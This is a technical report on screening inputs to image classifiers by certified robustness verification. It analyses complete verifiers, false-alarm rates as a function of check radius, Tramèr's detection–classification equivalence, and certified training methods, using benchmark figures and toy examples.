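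Wong and Kolter's bound can lose precision in the triangles and again in the backward pass, which may not find the best bound the triangles allow. To measure the second loss, they solved the full linear program for their robust MNIST network and found that the backward pass gave a bound extremely close to the optimum. Solving the program exactly would therefore clear few of the 1.71 points, and clearing many more would require a verifier more precise than the triangles allow.

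### How complete verifiers remove the slack

A complete verifier does this by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network, it can treat x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. Both neurons output 0 in the first case and x in the second, so the margin is exactly b in each. The verifier then certifies the prediction for every positive b.

The same method works for any ReLU network. Once the verifier has fixed each uncertain ReLU as off or on, the network is linear and a linear program finds the true worst case. But k uncertain ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a million for twenty ReLUs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Branch and bound avoids most of them because it splits a case again only where the quickly computed bound fails.

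*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' descriptions of several such tools. PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a true or false answer "given enough time". NNV first searches quickly for counterexamples. If it finds none, it tries a rough bound, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only when both fail. A screening system could work in the same order and run long computations only on inputs that the faster methods leave undecided.

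No known complete verifier is fast on every input. Marro proves that attacking a classifier is NP-complete, so a proposed alteration can be checked quickly by running the classifier, but finding one may take exponentially long. A complete verifier faces this problem when it has to rule out every alteration. Marro also proves that finding parameters that make a classifier robust is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Each candidate set of parameters must withstand every possible alteration, and most complexity theorists believe this problem is harder still. If they are right, then in the worst case it is harder to move a real boundary away from an input by choosing new parameters than to find out whether the boundary is there.

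Marro also proposes a detector, Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming input and flags it if the attack finds a decision boundary nearby. This amounts to complete verification if the attack is exact. A fast heuristic attack raises no flags from loose bounds, because the detector flags an input only when the attack finds a nearby one that the classifier labels differently. But detection is no longer guaranteed, because the detector accepts an input if the attack misses a nearby boundary.

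### What they can clear in practice

Worst-case results do not show how long a verifier takes on ordinary inputs. The 2026 competition is a better guide, since the organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, though many of these came from small networks or from tasks such as aircraft control.

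Two sets of problems directly measure what case-splitting adds. Their designers took small colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet collections and left out every image that a quickly computed bound could certify. A system using only that bound would have flagged all the images that remained. Within 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images safe, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 undecided. On TinyImageNet it proved 139 of 200 safe, found counterexamples for 38 and left 23 undecided. The designers chose how many images with known adversarial examples to keep, so these proportions may not match those among all flagged images. Within these two sets, though, most of the flags would have been due to a loose bound.

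Case-splitting helps much less on other networks. In a set of 150 malware-classification problems, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Another set of 180 problems used networks trained in three different ways on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with about 30 seconds per image. Of these problems, 127 had real counterexamples. SuperSimple proved 21 and α,β-CROWN proved 25, so case-splitting would have cleared only four more images.

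Ladner and colleagues also report results for six classifiers trained with recent methods to be certifiably robust. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. Their accuracy figures and timeouts allow the same kind of split as before, in percentages of the test set. The split assumes that every timeout occurred on a correctly classified image, since a misclassified image is already a counterexample and needs no search.

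| Images and ε | Network | Flagged but correct | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 17.50 | 10.92 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 25.09 | 10.76 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 21.70 | 20.36 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 23.14 | 21.82 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 13.40 | 11.04 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 13.54 | 9.53 | 4.01 |

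For the two networks at 8/255, unlimited computation could lower the flagged-but-correct rate by at most 1.34 points, because the verifier has already found real boundaries near almost all of the flagged images. For the wide network at 2/255, however, more than half of the flagged-but-correct images are timeouts. This network has slightly higher clean accuracy than the narrower network at the same radius and about the same share of counterexamples, but its flagged-but-correct rate is 7.59 points higher. Timeouts account for the entire increase, so the wide network appears to be harder to verify but no more fragile.

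The checks behind these figures used far more computation than would be practical in most live systems. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, and those alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. A system with a shorter time limit would flag more images.

The competition included 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, with time limits averaging about six minutes. Eighteen of the problems had previously timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Vibecheck, a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the images safe, so bound propagation alone would have flagged every safe image in the set.

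The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, with time limits averaging 20 minutes. Some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer ReLUs uncertain. On two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 images safe within 100 seconds per image. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers had already shrunk these two models to make them easier to verify.

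Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer images were safe. No competitor found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier. On other benchmarks, ACT returned ten results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Its result on the transformer images is therefore weak evidence that the remaining 77 flags are avoidable.

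### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Even when the boundary is real, it may be in a reasonable place. A badly written 0 may look much like a 6, so a classifier that switches between the two after a tiny change is not necessarily wrong. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the classifier's new label for the altered image. Their term applies to the altered image that the verifier finds, while a false alarm in this report is a flag on a benign input.

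Afzal and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Asking experts about every counterexample would have been impractical, so they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if roughly 30% of the panel assigned it. At a radius of 0.03, the new label was acceptable for 48 of the 695 counterexamples to a small MNIST network, or 6.9%, and for 12 of the 615 counterexamples to a CIFAR-10 network, or 1.95%. Across the other networks and radii, the share ranged from 2.8% to 8.8% on MNIST and reached 4.9% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the MNIST rate is higher because more digits resemble two classes at once.

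They then checked the counterexamples to the first network of each kind by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 labels that the panel had accepted were plainly wrong, and 44 of the 647 that it had rejected were reasonable. That makes 79 acceptable labels out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper reports 12.86%, which does not match its counts. The same check on CIFAR-10 gives 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

Afzal and colleagues tried a more tolerant check on the same MNIST network, allowing the classifier to switch between any labels that the panel considered acceptable for the original image. The number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number proved safe rose from 294 to 307. These shares might suggest a larger drop, of about one in nine of the flags that come from real boundaries. But for most of the ambiguous images, the verifier found another alteration that led to a plainly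 wrong label. In one example, the first counterexample turned a 7 into a 1, which the panel considered a fair reading of the original. Under the tolerant check, the verifier found another alteration within the same radius that the network labelled 8.

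## How the flag rate depends on perturbation size

The system flags a benign input when its certified radius is smaller than the check radius r, whether the cause is a real boundary or a loose bound. The benign flag rate at r is therefore the share of benign inputs with a certified radius below r. This rate cannot fall as r grows, because a proof that the label stays the same within 0.2 of an input also covers every smaller distance.

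A designer can find the flag rate for every r from one set of measurements. For example, if the designer computes the certified radii of 1,000 unaltered inputs and sorts them, the 51st smallest is the largest check radius that flags no more than 50 of them, or 5%. The inputs do not need true labels, because the run-time check uses only the predicted label, but they must resemble the ones the system will receive.

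Finding a radius takes longer than checking a single distance. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured radii on 12 small MNIST networks by running a complete verifier at a series of distances, narrowing the range with each result. With two queries running at a time, each image took about 12 queries and nearly two hours on average. Distances close to the true radius were the hardest to decide. If the verifier ran out of time or memory there, they recorded the largest distance already proved robust. These failures lower the measured radii and so raise the estimated flag rate, as loose bounds do. They affected 2.6% of images on these 12 networks, but more than three quarters on two conventionally trained convolutional networks.

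### An exact case with two classes

Suppose every input is a single number. Half the inputs are cats, normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The other half are dogs, with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. As in the earlier example on a number line, the classifier labels positive numbers "cat" and negative numbers "dog", and no classifier could be more accurate for these distributions. Each input's certified radius is its distance from the boundary at 0.

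The classifier misreads a cat that falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, which happens 2.28% of the time, and the same holds for dogs. The system flags every input between −r and r. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the benign flag rate is

Φ(2r − 2) − Φ(−2r − 2).

| Check radius r | Benign flag rate | Flagged but correct | Flagged and wrong | Accepted but wrong |
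|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20% | 1.32% | 0.88% | 1.39% |
| 0.25 | 6.06% | 4.41% | 1.65% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 15.73% | 13.59% | 2.14% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 50.00% | 47.72% | 2.27% | under 0.01% |

At a small radius, many of the flags are useful. At r = 0.1, 40% fall on inputs the classifier gets wrong. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the flag rate by almost ten percentage points but catches only another half a point of errors, because few errors remain unflagged.

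The flag rate also climbs faster as r grows. Near zero, an extra 0.01 of radius adds about 0.22 percentage points. At r = 0.5 it adds 0.49 points, and at r = 1 it adds 0.80, because the edges of the flagged band have reached the middle of each class, where inputs are densest. More compact classes would lower these rates, but a better verifier or a better boundary could not. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the flag rate at r = 0.5 would be 2.28%.

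A loose verifier has the same effect as a larger check radius. If it can prove only half of each true radius, a check at 0.25 flags the inputs a perfect verifier would flag at 0.5, or 15.73% of inputs instead of 6.06%. The fraction of the radius that real verifiers lose varies between inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, compared a fast incomplete verifier with a complete one on an MNIST network of about 100 neurons. Except for some zeros, the fast verifier's radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. Excluding those zeros, a fast check at 0.01 would flag no more images than an exact check at 0.023.

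### Small changes to many pixels

Published work on images uses much smaller radii than the example does, often a few hundredths or less on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of that size is less restrictive than it looks, because the attacker can change every pixel by up to that amount at once.

The effect can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, and chooses between two classes by the score's sign. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm) by choosing the direction of each pixel's change, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker can change it by up to ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights (their ℓ2 norm). An input's exact radius is therefore the absolute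 value of its score divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights under an ℓ∞ budget, or by their ℓ2 norm under an ℓ2 budget.

For n pixels, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is at most √n times their ℓ2 norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the ratio is 28 when all the weights have the same absolute value, about 22 when they are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, and 1 when the classifier relies on a single pixel.

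Now suppose that the cats and dogs are images of 784 pixels. Each pixel has a mean of 1/28 for cats and −1/28 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A classifier that used only one pixel would be wrong 47% of the time. Averaging all 784 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 28, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average has the same clean error as before, 2.28%.

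Under an ℓ∞ budget, moving every pixel by r moves the average by r, so a check radius of 1/28, or about 0.036, flags half of all images. This radius is a fourteenth of the noise in a single pixel. Under the ℓ2 norm, as on the line, the system flags half of the images at a radius of 1.

Deep networks are not linear, but an ℓ1 norm also sets the attacker's term in Wong and Kolter's bound.

### Radii measured on real networks

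Wong and Kolter found that radii on MNIST rose from about 0.007 to about 0.1 after robust training, or from less than two steps to about 25 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They expected radii of about 0.1 because they had trained the network for a budget of exactly 0.1. If many radii are just above 0.1, a check at a slightly larger radius would flag far more digits than a check at 0.1.

A small increase in the check radius can sharply raise the flag rate. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small MNIST network by the standard method, changing only the random seed, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, allowing five minutes for each check. On average, 81.6% of the images had a certificate at a radius of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. A detector that flags images without a certificate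 would therefore have flagged an average of 18.4%, 45.7% and 77.7% of these unaltered images, so raising the radius by a third would have more than quadrupled the flag rate.

The ten copies also had similar accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified shares at a radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points and differed by as much as 83 points. A steep curve would explain this. If most radii lie close to 0.007, a seed that shifts them all slightly up or down moves a large share of the images across the check radius. A further test by Le and Cao fits this explanation, since the copies that certified more images in one half of the test set also certified more in the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

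The uncertified share rose less steeply with radius on a second task, recognising frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Tripling the radius from 0.0003 to 0.0009 raised the average share from 22.7% to 60.9%. The standard deviation between seeds was also smaller, at most 11.8 percentage points. But the correlation between the two halves of the test set fell as low as 0.31, so choosing a seed that produces few flags in testing may not reduce flags much in use.

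Because the curves have different shapes, the network that raises fewer false alarms at one radius can raise more at another. Bosman and colleagues found this with two of their MNIST networks, using training images that each network classified correctly. At a radius of 0.012, the first network would have flagged none of its images and the second 7%. At 0.04, the first would have flagged 51% and the second 34%. A flag rate published for one radius is therefore weak evidence about which network to use at another.

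For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms are normally distributed. The flag rate then depends on the ratio of r to the median radius. For example, if the median is 0.04 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6, a check at 0.01 would flag 1% of inputs, a check at 0.02 would flag 12%, and a check at 0.04 would flag half. The test that Bosman and colleagues used cannot prove that a distribution is log-normal, and they had at most 100 images per network and data set. The test rejected a log-normal distribution for many of the other networks they studied, including most of the MNIST networks trained to resist attacks. A designer would therefore do better to count the measured radii below r than to rely on a formula.

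The radii of training and test images did not differ significantly, so for similar networks the training set may give a usable estimate of the flag rate among correctly classified inputs. Different networks do not necessarily flag the same images, however. The rank correlation of the radii between pairs of networks averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

A single check radius can also produce different flag rates for different classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the radii of different MNIST classes and found significant differences in most cases. At some check radii, a system would then flag one digit more often than another, even if the overall flag rate were acceptable.

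### Checking the full budget or half of it

The designer has to choose r for a given attack budget ε. A check at r = ε catches every change within the budget that alters the label, whatever the original input was. A check at r = ε/2 raises fewer false alarms, but it is guaranteed to catch such a change only if the system would have accepted the original input.

The proof relies on the fact, observed earlier, that the certified neighbourhoods of an original and its adversarial version cannot overlap. If an attacker moves an accepted original by at most ε and changes its label, the midpoint lies within ε/2 of both inputs. The original's certificate guarantees that the midpoint has the original's label. The altered input has a different label, so it cannot also have a certificate of radius ε/2, and the system flags it.

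The proof does not cover originals that the system would have flagged. If ε is 0.5 in the example on the line, halving the check radius from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the benign flag rate from 15.73% to 6.06%. But an attacker can move a correctly labeled cat from 0.1 to −0.4, where the classifier labels it "dog". Its certified radius is now 0.4, so it passes a check at 0.25, although a check at 0.5 would have flagged it.

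By the same reasoning, a check at an intermediate radius r catches every attack within the budget on originals with a certified radius of at least ε − r. The next table gives the results for the same example with ε = 0.5. An original is "exposed" if the classifier labels it correctly but an attacker could turn it into an error that the check accepts. All percentages are shares of benign inputs.

| Check radius r | Benign flag rate | Exposed originals | Exposed originals the system would have accepted |
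|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.73% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 11.25% | 1.32% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.61% | 3.20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6.06% | 4.41% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.20% | 9.23% | 7.91% |

When r is below ε/2, some originals that the system accepts can be altered so that it mislabels them without flagging them. With r = 0.1, for instance, it accepts a cat at 0.3 and also the altered version at −0.2, which it labels "dog".

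Whether half the budget is enough depends largely on who chooses the original inputs. An attacker who can only tamper with other people's inputs succeeds on at most 4.41% of them in this example, but one who submits their own inputs can search for an original near the boundary, and may need only one. Only the full check guards against that, and it produces more than twice as many false alarms.

Leino and colleagues state the weaker guarantee as a property of the whole model. They call a model ε-globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same output, or at least one of them receives ⊥, which means no answer. This property can hold at every input because the model outputs ⊥ in a band between the classes, which must be at least ε wide. With the half check on the line, the band runs from −0.25 to 0.25. Ordinary robustness cannot hold at every input unless the classifier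 gives all inputs the same label, since some inputs always lie next to a boundary.

They prove in their second theorem that a GloRo Net, their network with a built-in Lipschitz check, is ε-globally robust if it checks at ε/2. The proof uses the same midpoint. They note that this is operationally the same as returning a prediction only when a verifier can certify it at ε/2.

Global robustness does not protect the cat at 0.1, because the model rejects the original and the definition then allows any label on the altered version. Like Zhang and colleagues' definition of a certified detector, it also allows the model to reject every input. Training is meant to leave few real inputs in the band.

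### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Tramèr (2022) shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the factor of two links any detector, certified or not, to some classifier without a refusal option, if computing time is ignored.

The result depends on how one scores a detector. Tramèr's robust risk with detection is the share of inputs that the detector misclassifies or flags when unaltered, or that an attacker within the budget can alter so that the detector accepts a wrong label. Because flags on unaltered inputs count as failures, a detector can't score well by flagging everything. For a classifier that always answers, the robust risk is the share of inputs that an attacker within the budget can make it misclassify, including those it misclassifies unaltered.

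Theorem 5 in the paper shows how to build a detector from a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2, so that the detector's robust risk with detection is at most β at the full budget ε. The detector is the half check with a perfect verifier. It runs the classifier on an input, searches every input within ε/2 for a different label, and flags the original input if it finds one.

In the example on the line with ε = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can make the classifier wrong on 6.68% of inputs. The half check also fails on 6.68% at the full budget of 0.5, because it flags 6.06% of unaltered inputs and accepts another 0.62% with the wrong label. By the same measure, the full check fails on 15.87%. The half check scores better because the measure already counts a flagged original as a failure, so an attack on that original doesn't add another. This score is a poor basis for choosing between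 the two checks if the designer considers a false alarm much less harmful than an accepted attack.

Tramèr points out that a certified classifier gives an efficient approximation of this detector, though a loose verifier may flag more inputs.

The theorem is stated for every distance metric, but its proof requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input, and some metrics do not provide one. For example, if inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and distance is the number of changed digits, no string lies between two that differ in a single digit. If the attacker may change one digit, a check at a distance of one half covers only the string itself, so it always succeeds and detects no adversarial examples. A check at the full distance still works. Images stored as whole-number pixel values do not have this problem as long as the verifier also covers all the fractional values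 in between, as bound propagation does.

The converse, Theorem 4, builds a classifier from a detector. If the detector has robust risk β at ε, the classifier has robust risk of at most β at ε/2. When the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts and returns the detector's label for that point, or guesses if it finds none.

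If the detector succeeds on an original, the classifier correctly labels any version of it that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered input, its label is correct. If the detector flags it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts. The search always finds one, because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε from the original, and the detector gives no wrong label to inputs that close. On the line, an attacker might move a cat from 0.3 to 0.05, where the half check flags it. The search then covers everything from −0.2 to 0.3. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 0.25 and 0.3, and all are labeled "cat".

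The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search is usually impractical for a deep network, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. This construction keeps the detector's clean accuracy. The reverse construction, the half check, loses some of the original classifier's clean accuracy because it answers correctly only on unaltered inputs where that classifier was both right and robust at ε/2.

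Tramèr used Theorem 4 to test the results claimed for 14 published detectors that had no certificates. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known in 2022. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly succeeded on 75% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that budget. Stronger attacks had already broken several of the detectors. The theorem alone does not prove such claims false, because a slow search might in principle make classifiers much more robust, though researchers knew of no way to achieve this.

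Another detector's reported MNIST results use an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is too large for the data. It is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one real image with another. A certified system that checked the full budget would have to flag every correctly classified image within 8.9 of a correctly classified image of a different digit.

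### A threshold chosen for its false-alarm rate

A designer can also choose the flag rate first and set r to match, as Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. They compute an approximate certified radius for each input and reject the input if the radius is below a threshold, chosen for the number of false alarms the application can tolerate.

The test used an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy. Some of the altered images came from the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Others came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the percentage flagged among the first 100 images of each kind.

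| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified, unaltered | One-step attack, 0.1 | Smallest-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 89 |
| 0.008 | 2 | 66 | 88 | 96 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.012 | 8 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.016 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the system flags 3% of the correctly classified digits, three quarters of the misclassified ones and nearly all the attacks. But the proof covers only changes of up to 0.01, or up to 0.02 if the system would have accepted the original. The one-step attack made changes five to ten times larger, and 5% of its images passed. The higher detection rates in the table come from tests of particular attacks and are not guaranteed.

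Full protection against changes of 0.1 would require a check at 0.1, and even the weaker guarantee would require one at 0.05. None of the radii that Liu and colleagues computed for this network exceeded 0.04, so either check would have flagged every image they measured. The method can still offer a guarantee, but the network's radii and the chosen flag rate limit the size of the changes it covers.

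The attack that makes the smallest changes was easier to catch because it stops just past the boundary, leaving the altered image with a very small radius. A larger change can carry the image further into the wrong class, where its radius grows. On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, the average radius was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for images altered by the one-step attack at 0.1. No threshold could have separated the two groups well, although the comparison used only ten images of each kind.

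Liu and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knew about the threshold might produce altered inputs with large radii. As a defence, they proposed testing whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution, reasoning that an attacker would struggle to match both the size and the distribution. But their rule accepts an input if its radius is above the threshold or if it does not disturb the distribution, so it accepts an altered input with a large radius even if that input disturbs the distribution. Adding the test can therefore make the system accept more inputs than the threshold alone would, but never fewer.

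The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. A statistical test using 100 images per network rejected it for nine of the 34 networks. Bosman and colleagues, who computed radii with a complete verifier, found that a log-normal distribution fit the radii of their standard MNIST networks better.

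## How training changes the flag rate

At a given check radius, the flag rate depends on the network's certified radii, which depend largely on training. Standard training lowers a loss computed only on unaltered inputs. That loss does not depend on the distance to the nearest decision boundary or the tightness of a verifier's bounds, so training can leave boundaries very close to the data and bounds too loose to use. Wong and Kolter's standard MNIST network is a typical example, since the verifier certified no digits at a radius of 0.1.

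Adversarial training addresses flags caused by nearby decision boundaries, but not those caused by loose bounds. At each step, it attacks the current network and trains on the altered images instead of the originals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares adversarially trained networks with networks of the same design trained to be certifiable using the paper's own method, AD-CERT. The next table uses its CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. As in the earlier split, a successful attack proves that a boundary is nearby. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. All rates are percentages of the test set.

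| Training | Clean error | Flagged but correct | Boundary proven | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 11.33 | about 88.67 | 16.26 | about 72.41 |
| Certified (AD-CERT) | 20.79 | 14.13 | 10.82 | 3.31 |

The adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on more images than the certifiable one, 72.41% against 68.39%, but it is useless for screening because none of the first ten images yielded a certificate within 1,000 seconds. The approximate figures therefore assume that it has no certifiable images. Ten images is a small sample, and all ten would fail about 6% of the time even if a quarter of all images were certifiable. But the four other adversarially trained networks in the study gave the same result. Certified training removed most of the flags by making proofs possible, but it nearly doubled the clean error.

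### The worst-case loss

Robust training aims to minimise the average, over the training inputs, of

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x,

where y is the true label and L is the cross-entropy loss. If s stands for the scores, L is log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)), summed over the rival classes i. Finding the exact maximum for every training image would take far too long. An attack gives a value that may be too low, and adversarial training minimises that value. Certified training instead minimises a value that is at least as high as the true maximum, which it obtains from a verifier's bounds.

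Gowal and colleagues compute this upper bound by setting the true class's score to its lower limit and every rival's score to its upper limit. They then train on a mixture,

κ · (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

In the earlier toy network, class A always scores 0.25 and class B scores 0.1 on the unaltered input. If A is the true class, the clean loss is 0.621. B can reach 0.2 with a budget of 0.05, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.668, and 0.3 with a budget of 0.1, which gives 0.718. With two classes, an input has a certificate exactly when its worst-case loss is below log 2, or 0.693, so this input has one at a budget of 0.05 but not at 0.1. At κ = 1/2 and a budget of 0.1, the training loss is 0.670.

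Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. They then lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target, and they found that ε had to be raised gradually.

Training can lower the worst-case loss by moving a boundary away from the data, or by tightening the bounds without changing any prediction. As an example of the second, suppose the two cancelling neurons from earlier give a margin of b + c·ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x), where c is a weight that training can adjust. The true margin is always b, but at x = 0 the interval bound is b − c·r. With b = 0.4 and r = 1, the certificate fails at c = 1 and succeeds once c falls below 0.4. Reducing c therefore lowers the worst-case loss without changing the clean loss.

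The same thing happens in real networks. Gowal and colleagues compared the robust error bounds from interval arithmetic with those from a slow, complete verifier on their 2018 networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 68.44% and 67.96%, so switching to the complete verifier would have cleared the flag on less than 0.5% of images. At 2/255 the gap was larger, with bounds of 55.88% and 49.98%.

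Certified training also leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch on or off within the budget, so a complete verifier has fewer cases to split. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, estimated the share of such ReLUs by running 50 noisy copies of each input. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the share after training with interval bounds was about a third of the share after a leading form of adversarial training.

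### Intervals, tighter bounds and smaller boxes

**Interval bound propagation (IBP)** is the method just described, which passes the whole box of possible inputs through the whole network. Large weights widen the intervals even where their effects would cancel, so training shrinks useful weights along with harmful ones, and the network loses some of its ability to tell classes apart.

**CROWN-IBP** bounds the hidden layers with intervals, then bounds the final scores with a backward pass similar to Wong and Kolter's. This gives tighter bounds than using intervals alone but takes more computation.

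Training with a tighter bound often produces a worse network, even though the bound is closer to the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) traces this to how the bounds change during training. The CROWN verifier replaces the lower edge of each ReLU's triangle with a single line. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1.01 and 0.99, the line is z = 0 and the output's lower limit is 0. If a small change in the weights shifts the range to between −0.99 and 1.01, CROWN switches to the line z = ẑ and the lower limit drops to −0.99. The true lower limit is 0 in both cases, which is what interval arithmetic gives. Gradient descent works badly on a loss with such jumps. The bounds from another relaxation, DeepZ, change continuously, but they were highly sensitive to the weights from very early in training.

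The rule has exceptions. When Mao and colleagues tuned all methods equally, CROWN-IBP gave a lower robust error bound than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (42.89% against 44.01%) and on TinyImageNet (77.86% against 80.18%), but a higher one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (67.41% against 64.72%).

**SABR** also propagates intervals, but from a smaller box. It attacks the image to find a point with a high loss, then propagates a box around that point whose radius is a fixed fraction of ε. The intervals widen less, so training restricts the weights less.

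**MTL-IBP** computes the loss twice, once on an attacked image and once with full interval bounds, and minimises

(1 − τ) · (attack loss) + τ · (interval loss).

The weight τ moves training between the adversarial and the certified kind.

The training losses in SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The detector's guarantee still holds, because after training the detector accepts only inputs that a sound verifier certifies. A poor training loss can therefore only increase the number of flagged inputs.

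These methods help more at small radii. On CIFAR-10, replacing IBP with MTL-IBP lowered the robust error bound from 44.01% to 35.59% at 2/255, but only from 64.72% to 64.59% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the interval bounds match the best possible ones. At small radii, the networks with the best certified accuracy had very loose interval bounds, so certification relied more on a complete verifier. Networks trained for large radii had much tighter bounds, and loosening them did not reliably help.

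AD-CERT replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a comparison to a teacher network, which Melis and colleagues have already trained adversarially. The new network receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the unaltered one. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, whereas the teacher's probabilities make the best margin finite. If the teacher gives 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", for example, the target is a score difference of log 4, or about 1.39.

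Training still requires choosing a weight for the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 in eight steps. Clean accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Once certified accuracy starts to fall, further gains in clean accuracy bring many more flags.

### Training a network with a reject score

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network, so an ordinary classification loss can train it. Let j be the predicted class, and let Kᵢ limit how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance. The score of the extra output ⊥ is

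s⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ sᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j)·ε ].

This is the highest rival score plus the most that the rival could gain on the predicted class within ε. A tighter version directly bounds how much the difference between the two scores can change, because the two may not be able to change at their maximum rates together.

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for cat and 1.2 for dog, and K is 1 for both. With ε = 0.25, the reject score is 1.7, so the network outputs "cat". With ε = 0.5, the reject score rises to 2.2, above the score for cat, so the network rejects the image.

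In training, ⊥ is never the correct label, so any probability assigned to it increases the loss. If the image is a cat, the loss is 0.37 without the reject output; with it, the loss is 0.78 at ε = 0.25 and 0.98 at ε = 0.5. Training can reduce this loss by widening the gap between the scores or by lowering K. Because K applies to the whole network, steepness anywhere raises the reject score of every image.

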